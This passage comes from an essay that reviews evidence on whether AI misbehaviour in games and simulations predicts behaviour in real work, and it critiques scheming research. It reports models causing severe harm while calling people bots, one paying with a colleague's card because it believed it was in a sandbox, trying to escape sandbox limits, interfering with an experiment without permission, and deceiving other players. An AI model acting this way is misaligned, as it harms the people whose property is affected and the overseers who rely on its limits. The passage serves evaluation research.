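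Anthropic's attempts to recreate the incidents in simulation fit the objection better. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs of one scenario, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described the whole environment as simulated or the people in it as bots or actors. This time it was right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the runs imply for real systems. It is also unclear whether believing this led the model to cause harm, because a model determined to finish its task might call the people fake in order to continue.

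These incidents don't show that a model which burns down a Minecraft village would burn down anything else. The models had been told to attack something, and a payroll system resembles a game much less than a training exercise resembles the internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That is least reassuring where real work resembles a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models, when unsure, may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. In one of those environments, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and justified it by saying it was in a sandbox. It was, so no one lost any money. But a model that treats any action as acceptable in a simulation can do damage when it mistakes a real system for one.

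Mythos 5 also seems to have kept going in these incidents partly because it had already started, much as the Diamond Maximizer kept placing gold in the game. When Anthropic added a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing in its input. If three more turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%.

### Chimpanzees, actors and scheming models

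Many of the complaints in earlier sections have a longer history. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee trained in sign language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and stories like this convinced many people that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and the field collapsed after he published.

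Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same reliance on anecdote in the claim that GPT-4 hired a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. A researcher had suggested the gig-work service and did the browsing for the model, and the prompts aren't public. repligate's account of Claude in Minecraft also omits the prompts, though repligate presented it as a story.

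They also find that many studies lack a proper control. One chess study counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, when some may have been bad moves. Another instructed models to underperform and found that they did, which shows only that models follow instructions. A model given two conflicting instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. This sounds alarming if one of them is to shut down, but not if the conflict is about which dessert to recommend. The treasure hunt with the lethal zone could include a similarly harmless control, such as a square that sends agents home without the treasure. If agents also avoid that square, a survival instinct isn't needed to explain why they avoid the lethal zone.

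Their last complaint is that words such as "pretending" and "willing" imply that a model has beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster. We can learn nothing fundamental about the actor from the gangster's crimes, nor can we use them to predict how the actor will behave offstage. This objection to game evidence applies to office scenarios too.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied online and accepted much of this, including the need for better controls. He argued that controls are essential for measuring how often a model tends to do something, since a prompt can produce almost any tendency, but that they matter less in red-teaming, which aims to disprove general claims such as "this model always follows its rules". One genuine counterexample is enough to do that. A complete log of an assistant knowingly demolishing a player's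 house would disprove the claim that it never does so, but would not show how often it does.

One reader rejected the complaint about applying words like "belief" and "desire" to models. He argued that if a model plays characters, those characters can have beliefs and desires, and that the default assistant is the character most users meet. Another reader added that any definition of strategic deception has to mention what the deceiver believes. Summerfield and colleagues want such words used with more care, not banned. In their view, calling something "deception" requires evidence that the agent had an accurate picture while giving a false one.

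The reply supports Cale's test more than it supports reports about Skyrim bandits. Cale puts the default assistant into Minecraft, so he tests the same character people use elsewhere, while a bandit's persona prompt replaces that character with another. The actor comparison also depends on the actor knowing when the play has ended, and the Anthropic incidents show that a model may not know this.

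### The same model in a town and at work

No published study seems to have tested the same models on matched situations in an open-world game and in office, coding or deployed work. Ahn and colleagues compared imposter win rates with honesty scores from outside the game, but the imposter role required deception.

Separate studies have one model in common, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It powered the Emergence World town that recorded no crime. Anthropic also gave it simulated coding and data jobs that it couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get past those limits in 70% of runs. (In its chart caption, Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but the chart shows a rate of 59% for Mythos 5.) In the laboratory scenario, Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 11 of 20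 runs, although it told the team each time. Grok showed the opposite pattern. The Grok 4.1 Fast town descended into fighting, but the later Grok 4.3 interfered in only 3 of 20 laboratory runs, the second-lowest rate of the 12 models.

The comparison is loose. The coding jobs were impossible by design, and the model that ran them was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The town's crime count couldn't have included a sandbox escape, and its residents could usually get by without crime. Sonnet 4.6 might have done as badly in a town where every honest way of earning credits had failed. But anyone who approved the model for coding work because it had behaved well in the town would have been badly misled.

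A proper study would keep the conflict the same and change the setting. Casey and colleagues' Minecraft game, in which only one player knows which room is deadly, would be suitable. In an office version, four agents could each need a server for the weekend, and only one would know which server will lose its data. The game distinguishes models well, by the kind of behaviour they show as well as by how often they deceive. GPT-5.6 Luna's most common honest behaviour was to steer others away from the deadly room without saying why (27% of its runs), while Claude Sonnet 5 mixed honest and deceptive behaviour in 24% of its runs. The researchers should score the informed agent's behaviour rather than the outcome, because at least one uninformed player entered the deadly room in 94% of runs, and only open disclosure made a difference.

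The study would also need the following:

- Several games and several work tasks. Shi and colleagues found that a model's honesty could change completely from one simple game to the next. If two games don't predict each other, there is little reason to expect either to predict office work. The agreement between two work tasks would show how much agreement to hope for.
- The same scaffold, amount of pressure and honest alternative in both settings. Otherwise a difference could come from an impossible task or a more convenient tool.
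- Different statements about what is at stake. Some runs in each setting could describe a real person's property, some a simulation, and some neither. This would show whether the belief that it is a game changes behaviour, which comparing Minecraft with an office can't show by itself.
- Enough models and runs. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 30 models about 0.36. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time would still have a clean record in 20 runs more than a third of the time.

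Real deployment is the hardest setting to include, because researchers can't let an agent steal from customers to see whether it will. Li and colleagues discuss a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The context is real, and nobody acts on the answer. However, the method tests only one step at a time, whereas the trouble in the security exercises built up over hours. Researchers could get closer to real deployment by running long tasks in a company's own systems, using test accounts and files that nobody needs, provided the model can't tell them from the real ones.
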